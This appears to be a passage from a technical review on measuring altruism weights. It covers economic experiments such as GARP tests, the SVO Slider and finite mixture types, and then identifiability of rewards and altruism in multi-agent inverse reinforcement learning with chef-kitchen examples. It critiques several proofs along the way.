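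Before fitting anything, Andreoni and Miller tested whether each student's choices were consistent with the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which rules out certain cycles in the preferences that a person's choices imply. Suppose a student has 75 tokens, each worth 2 points to her and 1 to the recipient, and she chooses payoffs of (30, 60), with her own listed first. When the token values are reversed, she chooses (65, 20). In the first problem she could have had (110, 20), which is better for her than (65, 20) and no worse for the recipient. In the second she could have had (45, 60), which is better for her than (30, 60) and no worse for the recipient. Her choices therefore imply that she prefers (30, 60) to (65, 20) and also (65, 20) to (30, 60). No utility function that rises with both payoffs can produce these choices, so estimating λ from them would be pointless.

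Only 18 of the 176 students broke any of the three consistency axioms that Andreoni and Miller checked, and only three did so by more than a small margin. People choosing at random would usually fail this test. When Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 of them, 78% broke the axioms when given eight problems and 95% when given eleven. But a student who keeps every token also passes, so the test can show that preferences are orderly but not whether they are altruistic.

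A person with a constant λ who makes no mistakes would pass every token when the price is below λ and none when it is above. Forty students (23%) kept everything, which fits λ = 0. Eleven (6%) gave the tokens to whichever person got more from them, which fits λ = 1. Another 25 (14%) always equalised the payoffs, which no constant λ predicts across these prices. The other 100 matched none of these patterns exactly, so Andreoni and Miller sorted them by the closest one. Counting these looser matches, 47% were selfish, 30% equalised payoffs and 22% maximised the total.

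For the in-between students they fitted a curved utility function,

$$U = \bigl(a\,x^{q} + (1-a)\,y^{q}\bigr)^{1/q},$$

where x is the student's own payoff, y is the recipient's, a measures selfishness and q controls how much the balance between the payoffs matters. The altruism weight at any point is how much of x she would give up for a little more y:

$$\lambda = \frac{1-a}{a}\left(\frac{x}{y}\right)^{1-q}.$$

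For the near-equalisers, Andreoni and Miller estimated a = 0.654 and q = −0.35. These values imply that λ is 1.35 when the student has twice as much as the recipient, 0.53 when their payoffs are equal and 0.21 when she has half as much. For the near-selfish group, λ varies much less, at 0.42, 0.32 and 0.25 in the same three cases. The name "near-selfish" may be too harsh, since at equal payoffs these students would pay 32 cents to give a stranger a dollar.

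This utility function can't produce a negative λ, and the usual budgets couldn't reveal one, because they only let a student help or not help. To look for one, Andreoni and Miller gave the last 34 students five more problems in which they couldn't change the division of tokens but could choose how much each token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. A student who held 10 tokens against the recipient's 130 could take $1 and let the recipient have $13, or set the value at 6 cents, so that the student got $0.60 and the recipient $7.80. Eight students (23%) cut the value at least once, and 71% of the cuts came in the two problems where the student got less than the recipient.

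### The SVO Slider Measure

Psychologists wanted something quicker. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced the SVO Slider Measure, which has six main items. Each is a line of possible payoffs between two endpoints, such as (100, 50) and (50, 100), and the person marks the point she likes best. The score is an angle computed from her average allocation to herself and to the other person:

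$$\text{SVO} = \arctan\left(\frac{\overline{\text{other}} - 50}{\overline{\text{self}} - 50}\right).$$

The formula λ = tan θ, which works for the weighted-sum form of SVO, doesn't convert this angle to λ. A person with a constant λ who makes no mistakes always picks an endpoint, and each item has one value of λ at which she switches from one end to the other. In the item from (100, 50) to (85, 85), she gives up 15 for the other person to gain 35, so she switches at 15/35, or 0.43. Across the six items, she switches at −0.43, 0, 0.41, 0.43, 1 and 2.33. Such people can therefore get only seven different scores.

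| True λ | Slider score | Category | λ from the tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.43 | −16.3° | Competitive | −0.29 |
| −0.43 to 0 | −7.8° | Individualistic | −0.14 |
| 0 to 0.41 | 7.8° | Individualistic | 0.14 |
| 0.41 to 0.43 | 28.6° | Prosocial | 0.55 |
| 0.43 to 1 | 37.1° | Prosocial | 0.76 |
| 1 to 2.33 | 52.9° | Prosocial | 1.32 |
| Above 2.33 | 61.4° | Altruistic | 1.83 |

The most common score in Murphy and colleagues' sample was 7.82°, which they describe as perfectly individualistic. A selfish person can get this score, since she doesn't care which option she picks on the one item that leaves her own payoff fixed. But someone willing to pay 40 cents to give a stranger a dollar would also get it. An observer who needs to know whether λ is 0 or 0.3 should add items where giving costs less.

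The Slider ranks people well but is less good at predicting their behaviour elsewhere. Forty-six people took it twice, a week apart, and their two scores had a correlation of 0.915, compared with 0.599 for 44 people who took the older Ring Measure twice. Of the people who took both measures, 98% gave answers that implied a consistent ranking of outcomes on the Slider, but only 55% did on the Ring Measure. In a separate group of 100 people who went on to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma for money, the correlation between Slider score and cooperation was 0.239, so the score accounted for about 6% of the variation. Cooperation in that game also depends on what a player expects the other to do, which the Slider doesn't measure.

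The six main items can't distinguish a person who wants equal payoffs from one who wants the largest total. Someone who wants equal payoffs scores 37.48°, while someone who wants the largest total can score anywhere from 37.09° to 52.91°. Murphy and colleagues added nine optional items to separate the two, in which the equal split and the largest total lie at different points on the line. Among 79 people who had answered prosocially throughout, 54% came closer to equalising and 45% closer to maximising the total. A single λ would therefore be the wrong model for roughly half of these people.

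### Fitting weights and sorting people into types

To estimate weights properly, an observer needs many choices per person, at many prices, when the person is ahead and when she is behind. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, collected such data from students in Zurich. Each student made 117 choices between two allocations and repeated all of them three months later. Thirty-nine were dictator games, with many prices close to zero to distinguish selfishness from weak altruism. The other 78 added an earlier move by the other player. For example, he might give up a sure (550, 530), where the student's payoff is listed first, and let her choose between (1050, 270) and (690, 390). He has been kind to her at his own expense, and she can reward him by choosing the second option.

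Bruhin and colleagues combined the logit rule with a version of Charness and Rabin's model, adding an adjustment for kind treatment. On average, students would pay about 33 cents to give the other player a dollar when ahead and about 10 cents when behind. If the other player had been kind, the amount they would pay when ahead rose to 50 cents at most. Being ahead or behind affected these students' choices more than the other player's earlier behaviour did.

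Of the 174 students who came to both sessions, 14 had to be dropped. These students switched back and forth as the price rose, so their estimated choice precision, β, was close to zero, and almost any λ fits their choices. The software still gives an estimate of λ for them, which a careless observer might report.

An average can also fail to describe any individual student. Up to 20% of the students paid to reduce the other player's payoff, which the average student in the model would do only by mistake. Estimating each student separately avoids this problem but gives noisy results. In the first session, the individual estimates of the weight when ahead ranged from −1.98 to almost 1.

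Bruhin and colleagues took a middle course with a finite mixture model, which assumes that the population contains a small number K of types, each with its own weights and choice precision. The likelihood of student i's record is

$$L_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, f_k(\text{choices of } i),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of type k in the population and $f_k$ is the probability that a person of type k would make those choices. The computer looks for the shares and weights that make everybody's records most likely. Nobody tells it in advance that there must be a selfish type or an altruistic one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each student belongs to each type.

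They chose three types because this number gave the clearest assignment of students to types relative to the improvement in fit. With two or four types, the estimates changed significantly over the three months. The first session's estimates convert to the following altruism weights:

| Type | Share of students | λ when ahead | λ when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 40% | 0.86 | 0.19 |
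| Moderately altruistic | 47% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Averse to being behind | 12% | −0.13 | −0.30 |

The −0.13 is not significantly different from zero. For the strong altruists, the 95% interval for λ when ahead runs from about 0.7 to 1.1. (Bruhin and colleagues' text has the third type paying 78 cents to take a dollar from someone who is ahead of them, but their own formula gives 30, as in the table.)

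Suppose a student can give up 117 points so that the other player gains 300, and would still be ahead. Under these estimates, a strong altruist would do this 80% of the time, a moderate altruist 12% and a student of the third type 19%. The probability that she is a strong altruist is 40% before she chooses, which is the share in the table. It rises to 80% if she makes the sacrifice once and to above 99% if she makes it three times. Bruhin and colleagues observed 117 choices per student, so they could confidently assign nearly everyone to a type.

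The types were fairly stable. Three months later, 76% of the students were classified as the same type, though only 9 of the 19 who had been averse to being behind were. The types also predicted behaviour in ten new trust games. Personality, demographic and similar measures explained 6% of the variation in whether students repaid trust. Adding predictions from the three types raised this to 35%, and adding each student's individual estimates as well raised it only to 37%. But students of the third type repaid trust about as often as the moderate altruists when repaying cost little, although their estimated weights predicted that they never would. Bruhin and colleagues suggest that these students may respond strongly to the context, and a trusting move is clearly kind.

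No purely selfish type appeared, and simulations showed that the method would have found one if it existed. Bruhin and colleagues think that earlier researchers labelled the moderate altruists selfish because their experiments didn't offer cheap enough ways to give. This is plausible, and the Slider scores above show how it can happen. But Bruhin and colleagues' model has no w, so some of the moderate altruism may instead be a small fixed liking for choosing the kinder option, which would also make students give when giving is cheap and stop when it is expensive.

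### How far the estimates agree

Students are a poor guide to the general population. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, studied 1,731 people broadly representative of the French- and German-speaking Swiss population. They grouped people directly by their choices, without assuming any utility function, and found the same three groups in all four of their datasets. The largest group, with 45% to 53% of people, was inequality-averse and would pay to lower the payoff of someone better off. Altruists made up 30% to 42%, and predominantly selfish people 10% to 24%. The most common type in the general population had no counterpart among the Zurich students, so an observer who started from the student types would have the wrong prior for a typical Swiss adult.

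Three types were again enough for prediction. Fehr and colleagues fitted a two-parameter utility function to each group and predicted 67% to 73% of choices in new situations exactly. Fitting the function to each individual separately did no better, at 68% to 70%. Gradient-boosted trees, a standard machine-learning method, reproduced at least 97% of the choices they were trained on but predicted only 28% to 33% of the new ones. This is good evidence for including even a crude model of how people trade off payoffs when the observer has to predict choices unlike those she has seen.

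Their selfish group is a minority, which agrees with the wider literature. Fehr and Charness (2025) review that literature in *Social Preferences* and conclude that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference.

Estimates agree less about people who are behind. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates of the Fehr–Schmidt model from 40 articles. The mean dislike of being behind was 0.467, with a 95% interval from 0.302 to 0.642, and the mean dislike of being ahead was 0.331. A person with these averages has λ = 0.49 when ahead and −0.32 when behind, while the average Zurich student had a positive λ in both cases. Differences between students and other people may explain part of this discrepancy, and so may retaliation in ultimatum games, which, as Charness and Rabin warned, can look like dislike of inequality.

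Stanley and colleagues find the reverse ordering, with dislike of being ahead stronger than dislike of being behind. They drew payoffs for both players at random from 1 to 5, which allows 625 games, and compared 526 utility functions to find the one that best described people's choices. In their estimates, most people put a reliably positive weight on a stranger's payoff but weight their own about nine times as much. As an altruism weight, this would be λ ≈ 0.11, well below the 0.49 from the meta-analysis. But the two numbers measure different things, because Stanley and colleagues' function has separate terms for altruism and inequality. Some of what the Fehr–Schmidt model counts as dislike of being ahead may appear in their altruism term, and vice versa.

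How much goes where depends on the exact shape of the function. Take a simple version in which every term is proportional to money:

$$U = A\,x + B\,y - E\max(y - x, 0) - G\max(x - y, 0).$$

Here A is self-interest, B altruism, E envy when behind and G guilt when ahead. Consider one chef with (A, B, E, G) = (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2) and another with (0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1). Going by A and B alone, the first weights her own payoff nine times as much as her colleague's, and the second four times as much. Yet both chefs have utility 0.7x + 0.3y when ahead and x when behind, so they would make the same choice in every dictator game. In this version, the observer can learn λ when ahead (0.43 for both chefs) and λ when behind (zero for both), but she could not learn from any amount of data how much of λ when ahead is altruism and how much is guilt.

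Stanley and colleagues can separate these terms because their function is curved. In their estimates, sensitivity to others' payoffs and to inequality grows more than proportionally with size. The nine-to-one ratio therefore depends on the curve being correct. An observer who only needs to predict choices can report the two values of λ without estimating the split between altruism and guilt.

Estimates also change when the model includes another motive. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) fits a mixture model to the choices of 96 people and includes a moral concern, meaning that a person considers what would happen if everybody acted as she does. One type, a third of the sample, placed no detectable weight on the other person's payoff, whether they were ahead or behind, but had a moderate moral concern. Such a person may help a stranger because she would want anyone in her position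 to help. If the observer's model has no term for this motive, her help will show up as a positive λ or as noise.

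## Why observing an agent with several partners can separate altruism from intrinsic reward

An observer in a working kitchen doesn't know how much either chef values a soup, and she can't change how much a chef gives up by helping. She has to infer both chefs' intrinsic rewards and altruism weights from the same recordings of what they did. Even unlimited recordings of one pair aren't enough to determine these quantities, but Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that recordings of the same chefs working in different pairs usually are. Their argument builds on earlier work about a single agent, whose rewards are ambiguous even when there is nobody else to care about.

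### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose two chefs each work alone with γ = 0.9. The first gets a reward of 1 for cooking a tomato and nothing for anything else. The second also enjoys picking tomatoes up and dislikes putting them back.

| Action | First chef's reward | Second chef's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a tomato | 0 | 0.45 |
| Hold it for another step | 0 | −0.05 |
| Put it back | 0 | −0.5 |
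| Cook it | 1 | 0.5 |

Picking up a tomato and cooking it on the next step is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to the first chef and 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 to the second. Picking one up and putting it back is worth 0 to both. Every plan that starts with empty hands has the same value for both chefs, so they behave identically.

The second chef's rewards come from the first's by potential shaping. To shape a reward, choose a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add

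$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here the potential is 0.5 when the chef is holding a tomato and 0 otherwise. Whatever the potential adds when she reaches a state, it takes away again on the next step. Over a whole plan, only the potential of the starting state is left, and she can't change where she starts. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping never changes which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains a converse: apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other change can alter the best policy in some environment.

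For an agent that follows the logit rule, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that fits a given policy. They assume that the agent gets a small bonus for keeping its choices random, which makes the logit rule the best policy. Write π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s, and T(s′|s,a) for the probability that this action leads to s′. Then for any function v of the state, the reward

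$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces exactly the policy π, and v(s) is the value of being in state s. No other reward does.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one, so n numbers remain free. In a kitchen with 3,420 states and five actions, the size that Villin and Dimitrakakis use, a single agent would have 17,100 rewards, and its behaviour would supply 13,680 independent numbers. The observer can tell how much the agent prefers one action to another overall, but not how much of that preference comes from the immediate reward and how much from later rewards.

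### What a second environment adds

The two chefs would make different choices from each other if they were less patient. Suppose each can either pick up the tomato or take another job that gives a reward of 0.6 immediately and ends the shift. At γ = 0.9, both pick up the tomato, which is worth 0.9 to each of them. At γ = 0.5, picking up the tomato is worth 0.5 to the first chef, who takes the other job, and 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 to the second, who still picks it up.

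Cao and colleagues proved that observing an agent under two discount factors, or in two environments that respond differently enough to its actions, determines its reward up to a constant. Adding the same constant to every reward never affects behaviour. The agent must have the same reward function in both environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the result in terms of shaping. The reward stays ambiguous if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward in both.

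There is a way to check for this. Let $T_a^1$ and $T_a^2$ be the tables of probabilities with which action a moves the agent between states in the two environments. Two potentials φ and ψ change the reward in the same way if

$$(I - \gamma_1 T_a^1)\,\varphi = (I - \gamma_2 T_a^2)\,\psi \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Suitable pairs of constant potentials always satisfy this, and they only add a constant to the reward. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stacked these equations for all the actions and proved that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

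$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1,$$

where |S| is the number of states. The two potentials together contain 2|S| unknown numbers, and the rank is the number of independent constraints on them. A rank of 2|S| − 1 leaves only the harmless constant free.

Some rewards stay hidden however many environments the observer uses. A chef may love rain, but nothing she does makes rain more likely, so her behaviour can't reveal this preference. Rolland and colleagues proved that a state variable that changes independently of the agent's actions, as the weather does, always prevents full identification of the reward. The observer can reduce the ambiguity by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few chosen features, such as soups delivered and steps walked, but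 may choose the wrong features.

The rank is also hard to compute reliably from data. Rolland and colleagues point out that small errors in the estimated probabilities can change it, so a matrix that should fail the test may pass. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how well conditioned the equations are, meaning whether small errors in the data cause only small errors in the answer.

### Colleagues as environments

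A colleague is part of the chef's environment. If one colleague blocks the pot and another keeps clear of it, the same step towards the pot has different results. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore vary the environment by giving the chef different colleagues, without changing the kitchen.

The proofs depend on many assumptions. The observer knows how the kitchen works, how patient the agents are, and exactly what policy each agent follows in each group. Every group is in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), and all agents have the same choice precision β, which the observer knows. Each agent keeps the same λ and the same intrinsic reward in every group. Intrinsic rewards lie between fixed bounds and depend only on the state and the agent's own action.

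Under these assumptions, the policy of agent i in a group of n satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_i(a|s) = r_i(s,a) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\bar r_k(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_i(s')\,|\,s,a] - V_i(s).$$

Here $\bar r_k(s)$ is the intrinsic reward that colleague k can expect on this step, given his policy, and $V_i$ is the value of a state to agent i, including her concern for the others.

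The altruism term doesn't contain the chef's action a, because everybody acts at the same time and her colleague's intrinsic reward depends only on the current state and his own action. The term is the same whether she passes the tomato or keeps it, so it cancels when she compares the two. λ can affect her choice only through $V_i(s')$, the value of the state she helps to bring about.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and when a chef passes a tomato, her colleague gets a reward of 1 on the next step and nothing else changes. If the chef's own liking for passing is w, her log-odds of passing are w + 0.9λ. The observer sees her pass 61% of the time, so her log-odds are 0.45. The table lists three chefs who would pass this often, and how each would treat a second colleague who gains nothing from tomatoes.

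| Own liking w | λ | Log-odds, colleague gains 1 | Log-odds, colleague gains nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| −0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | −0.45 |

If the chef passes to the second colleague half the time, her log-odds are 0, so w = 0 and λ = 0.5.

To infer λ correctly, the observer must have the right value for the chef's patience, γ. A chef with γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9 would produce the same log-odds of 0.45 and 0, and one with γ = 0 would show no concern for anyone, whatever her λ.

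### From one group to three

In the example, the observer already knew that one colleague gained 1 from a tomato and the other gained nothing. In a real kitchen, she also has to infer these rewards from the behaviour of colleagues who may themselves have altruism weights. Villin and Dimitrakakis approach the full problem in stages, first assuming that she knows every λ.

Their Proposition 1 concerns a single group. Even if every λ is known, intrinsic rewards are identifiable only up to potential shaping, where the probability of reaching each state depends on how the colleagues behave. So knowing how much the chef cares about her colleague would not remove the ambiguity about her intrinsic rewards that already exists when she works alone.

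The formula in Proposition 1 needs a correction when agents care about each other, and the paper doesn't give one. Suppose the chef has w = 0 and λ = 0.5, and her colleague's reward is shaped using a potential of 1 for the state in which he has the tomato. He now gets nothing when it arrives. Instead, he gets 0.9 × 0.61 = 0.55 one step earlier, whether or not she passes it. His behaviour doesn't change, but she no longer has any reason to help him, and her log-odds drop from 0.45 to 0. To keep her behaviour the same, the observer would also have to raise her own liking for passing by 0.45. The proof lacks this correction because it averages over the chef's actions instead of holding her action fixed. Each agent still generally has one free number per state, so the conclusion that one group isn't enough still holds.

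Corollary 1 adds a second group for one agent. Write $T_a^{g}$ and $T_a^{g'}$ for the probabilities of moving between states when she takes action a in groups g and g′. The condition is the one from Rolland and colleagues, with groups in place of environments:

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma T^{g}_{a_1} & I-\gamma T^{g'}_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma T^{g}_{a_k} & I-\gamma T^{g'}_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1.$$

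(The printed version leaves out the last γ, presumably by mistake.) This determines her intrinsic reward up to a constant if she is selfish, but otherwise her reward can still shift by a different amount in each state.

Suppose again that λ = 0.5 and that a tomato is worth 1 to colleague A and 0 to colleague B. Now suppose instead that the chef herself gets 0.5 whenever either colleague has a tomato, and that a tomato is worth 0 to A and −1 to B. A tomato in A's hands is still worth 0.5 to her, and one in B's hands is still worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. Her behaviour is the same under both explanations, so the observer has to look at what the colleagues do. If B loses 1 by holding a tomato, he should tend to avoid them.

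The proof of Corollary 1 also drops the altruism terms when it compares the two groups, although these terms can differ between groups. Restoring them makes the requirement stricter. With only two actions per state, the observer may be unable to tell which action the chef likes even when the rank condition holds. With five actions, as in the kitchen, the observer usually can.

Corollary 2 extends the same idea to all agents. Villin and Dimitrakakis conclude that if each agent appears in two groups and the rank condition holds for every agent's pair of groups, all intrinsic rewards are identifiable up to constants. For groups of n agents, three groups drawn from n + 1 agents can be enough. For example, three chefs who work in pairs need only the three possible pairings.

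However, changing a chef's colleagues is less informative than changing her kitchen, because a colleague can alter only the things he can affect. Suppose nobody can interfere after a chef picks up a tomato and before she cooks it. The observer then can't distinguish the two chefs in the first table, whatever colleagues they have, because the same potential works in every group. The rank condition fails, just as it does with the weather. A colleague who sometimes blocks the pot can make the condition hold.

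### Unknown altruism

Theorem 1 covers the observer's actual situation, in which she doesn't know λ. It concerns n + 1 agents, each of whom she has watched in two groups. According to the theorem, she can determine every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant if and only if the rank condition holds for each agent's two groups. If this is right, once she has watched enough groups she can infer the intrinsic rewards as well as if she had known λ from the start.

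The proof supposes that the observer has the wrong λ for one agent and asks what else she could change to keep the predicted behaviour the same. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider three possibilities:

- She could change the value of each state to the agent. The rank condition allows only a constant change, whereas the error in λ matters more in states where the colleagues do well.
- She could change the agent's own intrinsic reward. The required change depends on what the colleagues expect to get, so it would differ between the two groups.
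- She could rescale the colleagues' intrinsic rewards. If she doubles the chef's λ, she must halve what tomatoes are worth to her colleagues, and then she mispredicts how the colleagues themselves behave.

The proof rules out these changes one at a time, but an observer can combine several. In the tomato example, λ = 0.5 and w = 0 fit the chef's behaviour if tomatoes are worth 1 to A and 0 to B. So do λ = 1 and w = −0.45 if tomatoes are worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B. The second explanation changes both the chef's own reward and B's. B's behaviour might rule it out by showing that he doesn't want tomatoes, but the proof doesn't cover such combinations.

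Counting equations suggests that the theorem is nevertheless true in most games. If three chefs work in all three pairs, the policy equation applies to six combinations of chef and pair. With five actions, this gives 30 equations per state. The unknowns are 15 intrinsic rewards and six values per state, plus the three altruism weights. One pair of chefs would give ten equations and twelve unknowns per state, plus the two weights. The observer therefore has more equations than unknowns with three pairs, but fewer with one. Counting can't rule out special cases, though, and the theorem fails in at least two.

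In one of them, the intrinsic rewards of the chef's colleagues, A and B, are constant, so she can't help or harm them and her λ has no effect on her behaviour. The rank condition can still hold, because A and B may care about her to different degrees and therefore behave differently. The simplest example is a kitchen with only one state. Every entry in the matrix is then 1 − γ, so its rank is 1, as the condition requires. But no agent's action can affect another's intrinsic reward, so λ doesn't affect behaviour. The proof tacitly assumes that the rewards colleagues can expect vary from state to state.

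The other case is more worrying in practice. Suppose A and B are selfish and behave differently, but expect the same intrinsic reward as each other in every state. For example, one might like chopping and the other stirring, while both value tomatoes equally. The chef then has the same reason to help each of them, and her log-odds of passing a tomato are 0.45 with both. This could mean that she cares about them or that she enjoys the states in which they do well. The proof excludes this case on the ground that equal expected rewards would require identical colleagues, but two people can enjoy different things to the same extent.

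The rank condition compares how colleagues affect what happens in the kitchen. To learn λ, the observer also needs colleagues who gain different amounts from the chef's help. Colleagues whose gains match exactly in every state are almost certainly very rare, but similar gains are common, since most people in a kitchen want soup to get made. If tomatoes are worth 1 to A and 0.9 to B, the observer needs roughly a hundred times as many observations to estimate λ as precisely as when B gains nothing.

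An observer can sometimes recover λ, the level of altruism, even when the rank condition fails, so the "only if" half of the theorem does not hold for λ alone. For example, if we add weather that affects nothing to a kitchen in which λ is identifiable, the rank condition fails because the observer can't tell who enjoys rain. She can still recover λ by averaging over the weather.

Villin and Dimitrakakis admit that the condition is hard to verify in practice, especially when agents behave suboptimally or β is unknown, and that an observer can't freely choose agents to satisfy it. They sensibly treat the theorem as a reason to observe several groups and then use Bayesian inference. Any remaining ambiguity can appear as a wide or multi-peaked posterior over λ.

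### Where the common unit comes from

The theorem assumes that everybody has the same β, which gives λ the common unit it needs. Suppose the chef has β = 1 and her selfish colleague has β = 2. He values taking a tomato at 0.5, so his log-odds of taking it are 1. An observer who assumes β = 1 for both will mistake his greater consistency for a stronger desire and conclude that he values the tomato at 1. If the chef's log-odds of passing are 0.45 and she gets no intrinsic reward from passing, the observer will then estimate λ at 0.5, although its true value is 1.

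Knowing the shared β matters less. A wrong value rescales all the agents' inferred rewards by the same factor, which leaves every inferred λ unchanged. The bounds on intrinsic rewards also limit how much the overall scale can change.

### More than one equilibrium

A given reward function can have several QREs, contrary to what Villin and Dimitrakakis state, so the observer may not know which one the agents are playing. Suppose two chefs must each choose the left or right counter for a handover, and both get 1 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. If the second chef goes left with probability q, the first chef's log-odds of going left are β(2q − 1). At β = 4, there are three equilibria. Each chef goes left with probability 0.5 in one, about 0.98 in another, and about 0.02 in the third. The equilibrium is unique only when β is 2 or less.

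The example also works if the payoff depends only on the state. Let matching choices lead to a state in which both chefs get 1 on the next step. The payoff is now worth 0.9, and at β = 4 there are still three equilibria.

The paper cites *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) to support the claim that the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is unique. That result covers weighted zero-sum polymatrix games, which are networks of two-player games whose suitably weighted payoffs sum to zero. These include one-shot games between two chefs who each have λ = −1, but not games between chefs who want to help each other. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) proved that a QRE always exists in the games they studied. They also showed that, as the errors vanish, the logit version selects one Nash equilibrium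 in almost every game, but this doesn't rule out several QREs at a given β.

Most of the identification argument still holds when there are several QREs, because the observer works backwards from the policies she has seen, and these satisfy the policy equation in any QRE. But how much she can learn depends on which equilibrium the chefs play. If both choose a counter at random, neither can affect the chance of a match, so they would behave the same way whether matching were worth 1 or 10. If both go left 98% of the time, she can work out that matching is worth about 1.

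Having several equilibria causes more trouble when the observer reasons forwards from rewards to behaviour. Under the same rewards, the chefs might meet at the left counter or the right one, so she can't calculate a single probability for what she saw without deciding which equilibrium applies. The first of Villin and Dimitrakakis's two estimation methods requires this calculation, as does predicting how a new pair of chefs will behave.

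The observer must also avoid mixing recordings from different equilibria. Suppose a pair of chefs meets at the left counter on half the days and at the right counter on the others. Overall, each chef goes left half the time, which looks like random choice. She can detect the difference by checking how often the chefs choose the same counter, which is about 96% of the time if they switch between equilibria from day to day and 50% if they choose at random.

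## Choosing partners and situations that reveal the most

An observer who can change the kitchen rota, or add her own robot to the kitchen, can choose whom the chef works with and what the chef's help would achieve. This matters because if the chef's partner always behaves the same way, the observer can't learn part of what the chef wants, however long she watches.

### What a fixed partner hides

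Suppose a chef can either leave a tomato on the counter or carry on with her own dish, and carrying on is worth 0 to her. Her colleague picks up what she leaves half the time. One chef values leaving the tomato at 2 if he picks it up and at 0 if he doesn't. Another values it at 1 either way, because she likes having her hands free. Both expect a value of 1 from leaving the tomato, so at β = 1 both leave it 73% of the time. If the colleague starts picking up tomatoes 90% of the time, leaving one is worth 1.8 to the first chef, who does it 86% of the time, while the second chef still does it 73% of the time.

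Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this problem is general when a player's reward depends on both players' actions. If the players follow the logit rule and player 2 takes action b in state s with probability ν(b|s), single-agent methods can recover only player 1's average reward for each action,

$$\tilde R(s,a) = \sum_b \nu(b|s)\,R(s,a,b).$$

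With five actions each, player 1 has 25 rewards in every state, and the observer gets at most five averages.

One solution is to assume that the reward splits into one part that depends on player 1's action and another that depends on player 2's. The effective reward in Villin and Dimitrakakis's model has this form, since it adds the chef's intrinsic reward to λ times her colleague's, so nothing is hidden within a single step. But the chef also cares about later steps, and the future value to her of a tomato on the counter can depend on what her colleague does with it.

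Freihaut and Ramponi describe the whole set of rewards compatible with the behaviour rather than looking for a single one, and their example shows how large this set can be. Two hunters can each hunt stag or hare, and the observer sees both hunt stag. If this is a Nash equilibrium, the observer learns only that neither hunter would do better by switching to hare alone. In one compatible game, the hunters always get equal payoffs: 2 if both hunt stag, 0 if only one does and −1 if neither does. In another, both still get 2 from hunting stag together, but a hunter who switches to hare alone also gets 2, while his partner gets −1.

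A hunter in the first game hunts stag because it benefits him. In the second game he gets 2 whether he hunts stag or hare, so he may hunt stag out of concern for his partner or out of habit. The observer can't tell which because she has never seen what he does when his partner hunts hare.

Hunters' occasional mistakes help the observer infer their payoffs. In another version of the game, one hunter hunts stag 78% of the time and the other 89%. If the observer knows how precisely each hunter chooses and assumes that both have the same payoffs, she can treat their choices as coming from one reward function facing two different partners. She can then work out that a hunter gains about 3 by choosing stag over hare when his partner hunts stag, and loses about 1 when his partner hunts hare, but she can't determine the four payoffs themselves.

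Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, give an exact condition for when behaviour in a zero-sum game determines the payoffs. They assume the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. If the players have m and n actions and the observer knows their equilibrium policies, the logit rule gives m + n − 2 linear equations for the d weights. The weights are unique if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank d. Two chefs with five actions each give eight equations, so the observer can recover at most eight weights, which is too few to determine a full table of 25 payoffs.

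When the condition fails, Liao and colleagues estimate the set of compatible weights instead. More data brings the estimated set closer to the true one, but doesn't shrink it to a point. The method can't be used as it stands to infer altruism, because it is designed for zero-sum games, in which both players have λ = −1 by assumption.

### When one policy is never enough

In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) make the observer the leader in the game. She commits to a policy, and the follower responds to it by the logit rule. She knows her own reward and tries to learn the follower's. Bergerault and colleagues judge her estimate by how much reward she loses when she picks the policy that would be best if the estimate were correct.

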